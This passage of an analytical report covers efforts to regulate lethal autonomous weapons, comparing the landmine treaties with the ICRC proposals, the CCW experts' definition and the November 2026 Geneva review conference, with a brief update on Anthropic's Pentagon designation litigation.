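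Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials supported the request. The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. In the meantime, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, and a permanent injunction from the California court blocks the other designation.

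## What treaty makers have taken from missiles and mines

American courts can decide whether the Pentagon may exclude particular AI companies, but they have no authority over how other armies use AI. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and much of what they propose comes from older treaties. Anti-personnel mines are the most useful precedent, because governments regulated them in two very different ways within a year and a half.

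### Two treaties on one weapon

Amended Protocol II, adopted in May 1996, lets armies use anti-personnel mines as long as timers or guarded fences limit the danger. Members of the Ottawa Convention of September 1997 promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines that explode when a person steps on them or comes close. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, although they can ask for more time for the clearing.

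Many governments found the protocol too weak almost as soon as they had agreed to it. It still allowed armies to lay these mines, and it let members put off some technical requirements for up to nine years. The rules were also hard to comply with. A rich army could buy mines with timers and keep good maps, but many of the mines in countries such as Cambodia and Angola were laid by poor armies and rebel groups that did neither. The protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus, so any government that wanted to keep its mines could block a stricter text.

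In October 1996 Canada invited governments to return in just over a year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under rules that let them outvote objectors. The United States asked for exceptions for Korea and for the anti-personnel mines it mixes with anti-tank mines, as in the Gator system. The other governments refused, and the United States never joined the treaty.

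A complete ban is much easier to check than the protocol's limits. If a member of the Ottawa Convention lays a mine that a child's footstep can set off, anyone who finds it knows the member has broken the treaty. To prove a breach of the protocol, the finder would have to know how often that type of mine fails to self-destruct, or whether soldiers were watching the fence.

The Mine Ban Treaty doesn't cover command-detonated mines. In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), Human Rights Watch quotes a Canadian explanation that the soldier who fires one "makes a deliberate decision as to detonation", and infers that human control was an underlying principle of the treaty. This is only partly convincing, because the treaty also leaves anti-vehicle mines legal, and nobody controls when those explode. The aim stated in the treaty's preamble is to end the suffering and casualties that anti-personnel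 mines cause.

### The ban's record and the five withdrawals

The Ottawa Convention now binds 162 countries, including recent members Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga. According to Human Rights Watch, 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 157 members report having no stocks left. Nobody can work out how many people the destroyed mines would have hurt. Since 1999, 32 members have cleared all the anti-personnel mines they knew of.

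Even so, in 2025 mines and explosive remnants killed or injured people in at least 54 countries and areas, including 39 treaty members. Casualties in member countries can come from mines left over from old wars or laid by armed groups, so the figure doesn't mean that 39 governments broke their promise. Russia, Iran, Myanmar and North Korea, which never joined, used anti-personnel mines in the period that Landmine Monitor covered.

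Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026. Their governments argued that the threat from Russia, which borders all five, had grown. Human Rights Watch reports that Finland, Latvia and Lithuania intend to develop or acquire anti-personnel mines, and that Poland already appears to be producing or developing them.

Members can leave on six months' notice, but one that is at war when the notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. That is probably why Ukraine, instead of withdrawing, announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty while it fought Russia. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and Ukraine still fully bound. Ukraine has since made and used new anti-personnel mines, including some delivered by drones.

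The rule about wartime was meant to hold members to their promise when they would most want to break it. But it also gives a country that fears an invasion a reason to leave early, while it still can. The ban has therefore lasted best among countries that don't expect to need the mines. The treaty still has 162 members, and so far only Russia's neighbours have left.

Those neighbours still belong to Amended Protocol II, so any anti-personnel minefields they lay must have timers or guarded fences. The protocol also binds the United States, Russia and China, none of which accepted the ban. The weaker treaty has proved to be a useful fallback, though its critics in 1996 didn't expect to need one.

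### What the Red Cross wants to ban and limit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to combine the two approaches in a single treaty on autonomous weapons. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes banning weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. It would allow the rest but limit what they may attack, for how long, over how large an area, in what situations and on what scale. The ICRC has also long asked that people supervise these weapons and be able to step in and switch them off.

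The proposed ban on targeting people borrows its wording from the Ottawa Convention. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would prohibit weapons that are "designed or used" so that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person triggers them. The Ottawa definition refers only to design. Adding "used" matters for software because an army could buy a drone that recognizes lorries and later load it with a profile for soldiers.

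The old wording doesn't fit drones perfectly, because a mine responds to whoever steps on it, while a drone may ignore most people and attack those whose appearance matches its settings. The ICRC therefore also includes any weapon whose target profile represents people. A weapon that targets tanks would apparently remain legal even though there are people inside them, just as the Ottawa Convention doesn't ban anti-vehicle mines. But Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to approve attacks on crewed vehicles too.

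The ICRC supports this ban partly because of the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers, but also because of two risks that have little to do with battlefields. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort, and armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them.

The ICRC also wants to restore the limit to targets that are military by nature, which was in earlier drafts but had been removed by July 2026.

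### Other precedents, and the case for existing law

Human Rights Watch (2021), which helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, described the campaign's framework as similar to the ICRC's. Both would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. But the campaign's proposal starts with a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Because this duty applies to what people do rather than to a particular device, it could also cover software that picks targets for a person to approve.

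In its 2020 report, Human Rights Watch finds a precedent for each part of the proposal. Like the proposal, Additional Protocol I starts with a general duty, and then adds specific ones. In its rules on protecting civilians, the general duty is to distinguish them from combatants. Worries about control helped motivate the bans on biological and chemical weapons. A 1969 UN report pointed out that once these agents are in the air, an army can control them only as well as it can predict the weather.

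The precedent for acting early is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which the CCW's members adopted before anybody had used one in war. Human Rights Watch notes that surgeons and armies still use lasers for other purposes, which weakens the objection that a ban on autonomous weapons would hold back useful technology, but it concedes that blinding lasers are a narrower class of weapon. They were also fairly easy to give up, since no army relied on them. The ICRC cites the same precedent but warns that autonomous weapons are "already a reality", so governments have at least partly missed the chance to act as early as they did with lasers.

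The United States and Russia think existing law is enough. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* includes an automatic transcript of a meeting in September 2026. At that meeting, the Russian delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He said human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes. The American delegate wanted states to do more work on how existing rules apply to these weapons, and to share voluntarily how their armies follow those rules.

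The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. But it also forbade them with landmines before 1996, and armies still left mines across whole countries. Under a general rule, each commander judges each attack, and outsiders rarely find out what the commander knew. A specific ban removes that judgement, though it also forbids some uses that would have harmed no civilians, such as a minefield behind a well-guarded fence.

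### Keeping missiles and ship defences lawful

Nobody in Geneva expects navies to give up homing missiles, so the drafters need a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that excludes those missiles. In its *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts tried defining such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon could meet this definition even if someone had set the target's parameters beforehand. Read literally, the definition could include homing missiles such as the Harpoon.

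The group agreed on a narrower version on 4 September 2026. Just before that, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained the new wording, according to another automatic transcript from the United Nations. He said a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects to attack, it still counts as autonomous.

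This definition is very close to the American test for semi-autonomous weapons. A missile fired at a known frigate would fall outside it, while a Harpy searching for any radar of a certain kind would fall inside. It also has the same difficulties as the American test. The chair said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. Brimstone's search mode would therefore seem to make the missile autonomous even when a crew uses only laser guidance.

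Defences such as Phalanx still meet the definition because they can select targets unaided. Under the December draft, a weapon could count as autonomous even if armies used it only against objects. But meeting the definition doesn't make a weapon illegal. The draft prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, and a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea would normally pass that test. Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* reports that Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told Le Monde that warships' anti-missile systems comply with the laws of war. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado might well have passed the draft's test on paper too.

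For weapons inside the definition, the December draft borrowed heavily from Amended Protocol II. Under the draft, governments should limit a weapon's types of target, operating time and area, and make sure that people can switch it off in time "and/or" that it destroys or disables itself. The protocol sets a number of days and a maximum failure rate for some mines, but the draft set neither. The draft also included a limit on how many attacks a weapon may make by itself, which was unnecessary in mine law because a mine explodes only once.

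Governments weakened the text before they adopted it. The December draft said that states "shall refrain" from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the chair removed that paragraph in September. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. France later said that the text also lacked limits on a system changing its own mission settings. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates had removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

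After years of trying, the group agreed on a definition, which is some achievement when its members include the United States, Russia and China. But according to an article from West Point's Lieber Institute, the final report does little more than repeat existing law. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations.

### The review conference of November 2026

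The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Clubic reports that 95 of the parties supported a treaty.

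Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the UN talks by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Delegates then spent much of the week behind closed doors. The United States proposed five years of work on voluntary guidelines, according to an NPR report cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Israel also opposed binding rules.

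The parties reached agreement early on Saturday 21 November. A group of governmental experts has two years to "elaborate" an instrument, working by consensus. It will also recommend the instrument's legal status. Anews reports that a binding protocol remains an option, but nobody has committed to binding rules. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

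This goes slightly further than the previous mandate, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The experts now have to produce the instrument itself. But both mandates leave its legal nature undecided and let any one country block agreement. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

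Russia was the most visible obstacle, but not the only one. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians had obstructed the talks deliberately, while the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept. The same account, in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. NPR, however, counted France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. France said in September that it could support negotiations on an instrument but was ready to accept any mandate that everyone could agree on, which may explain the discrepancy.

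An unnamed diplomat told AFP during the talks that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Brazil's ambassador replied, in effect, that others were using Russia's opposition as cover. Even the draft that Russia blocked, which AFP saw, fell far short of the Ottawa Convention, since it would have launched talks on a protocol that mainly restated existing law, with new rules only "where appropriate".

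Most governments want more than this. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had opposed an earlier resolution when the full assembly voted on it in December 2024 (Perrin, 2025, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*). The American position appears to have hardened, although the two resolutions asked for different things.

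Supporters could leave the CCW and write their own treaty, as Canada's partners did in 1996 and as the countries that banned cluster munitions did in 2008. They could then outvote Russia, but Russia wouldn't have to join. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them elsewhere, because the CCW includes the countries that are building the weapons. A treaty without those countries could still discourage others from buying such weapons. But the withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention suggest that members bordering a heavily armed non-member would be the first to leave.

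### Where the comparison with mines misleads

By the time diplomats met in Ottawa, surgeons and clearance teams had been documenting mine injuries for years. Campaigners could show governments who had lost a leg, where, and to what type of mine. There is no such record for autonomous weapons. At the November conference, experts told the news agency DPA that there was no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, while campaigners said that armies had already deployed some. As with the V2U, examining a wrecked drone can't settle the dispute. Negotiators who wait for casualty figures like those for mines may therefore wait a very long time, even if autonomous weapons are killing people.

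A mine's mechanism is also simple and visible. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* contrasts a mine, which follows one fixed rule, with systems that interpret their surroundings and then act. Negotiators can name a pressure plate in a treaty, and an inspector can find one. But a drone that waits for approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Members of the Ottawa Convention could count the 55 million mines they destroyed, but nobody could verify the deletion of software in the same way, since an army could keep a copy.

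Many armies could also give up anti-personnel mines without losing much, because command-detonated charges were a partial substitute. An army whose radio links fail every day would lose much more by giving up drones that can finish an attack on their own. The five countries that left the mine ban did so because they decided they needed mines after all, and many armies may already think they need autonomous drones.

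The exemption for missiles is even harder to check than a ban, because it depends on what a crew had in mind when it fired. A tamper-proof log in each weapon, recording which target a person selected and when, might provide evidence much as a mine's visible trigger does. In August the ICRC urged governments to keep the draft's requirement that these weapons be traceable and explainable, and that requirement could support such logs. But outsiders would need permission to read them, and Turkey has already put on record that nothing in the experts' report should oblige it to share source code or training data.
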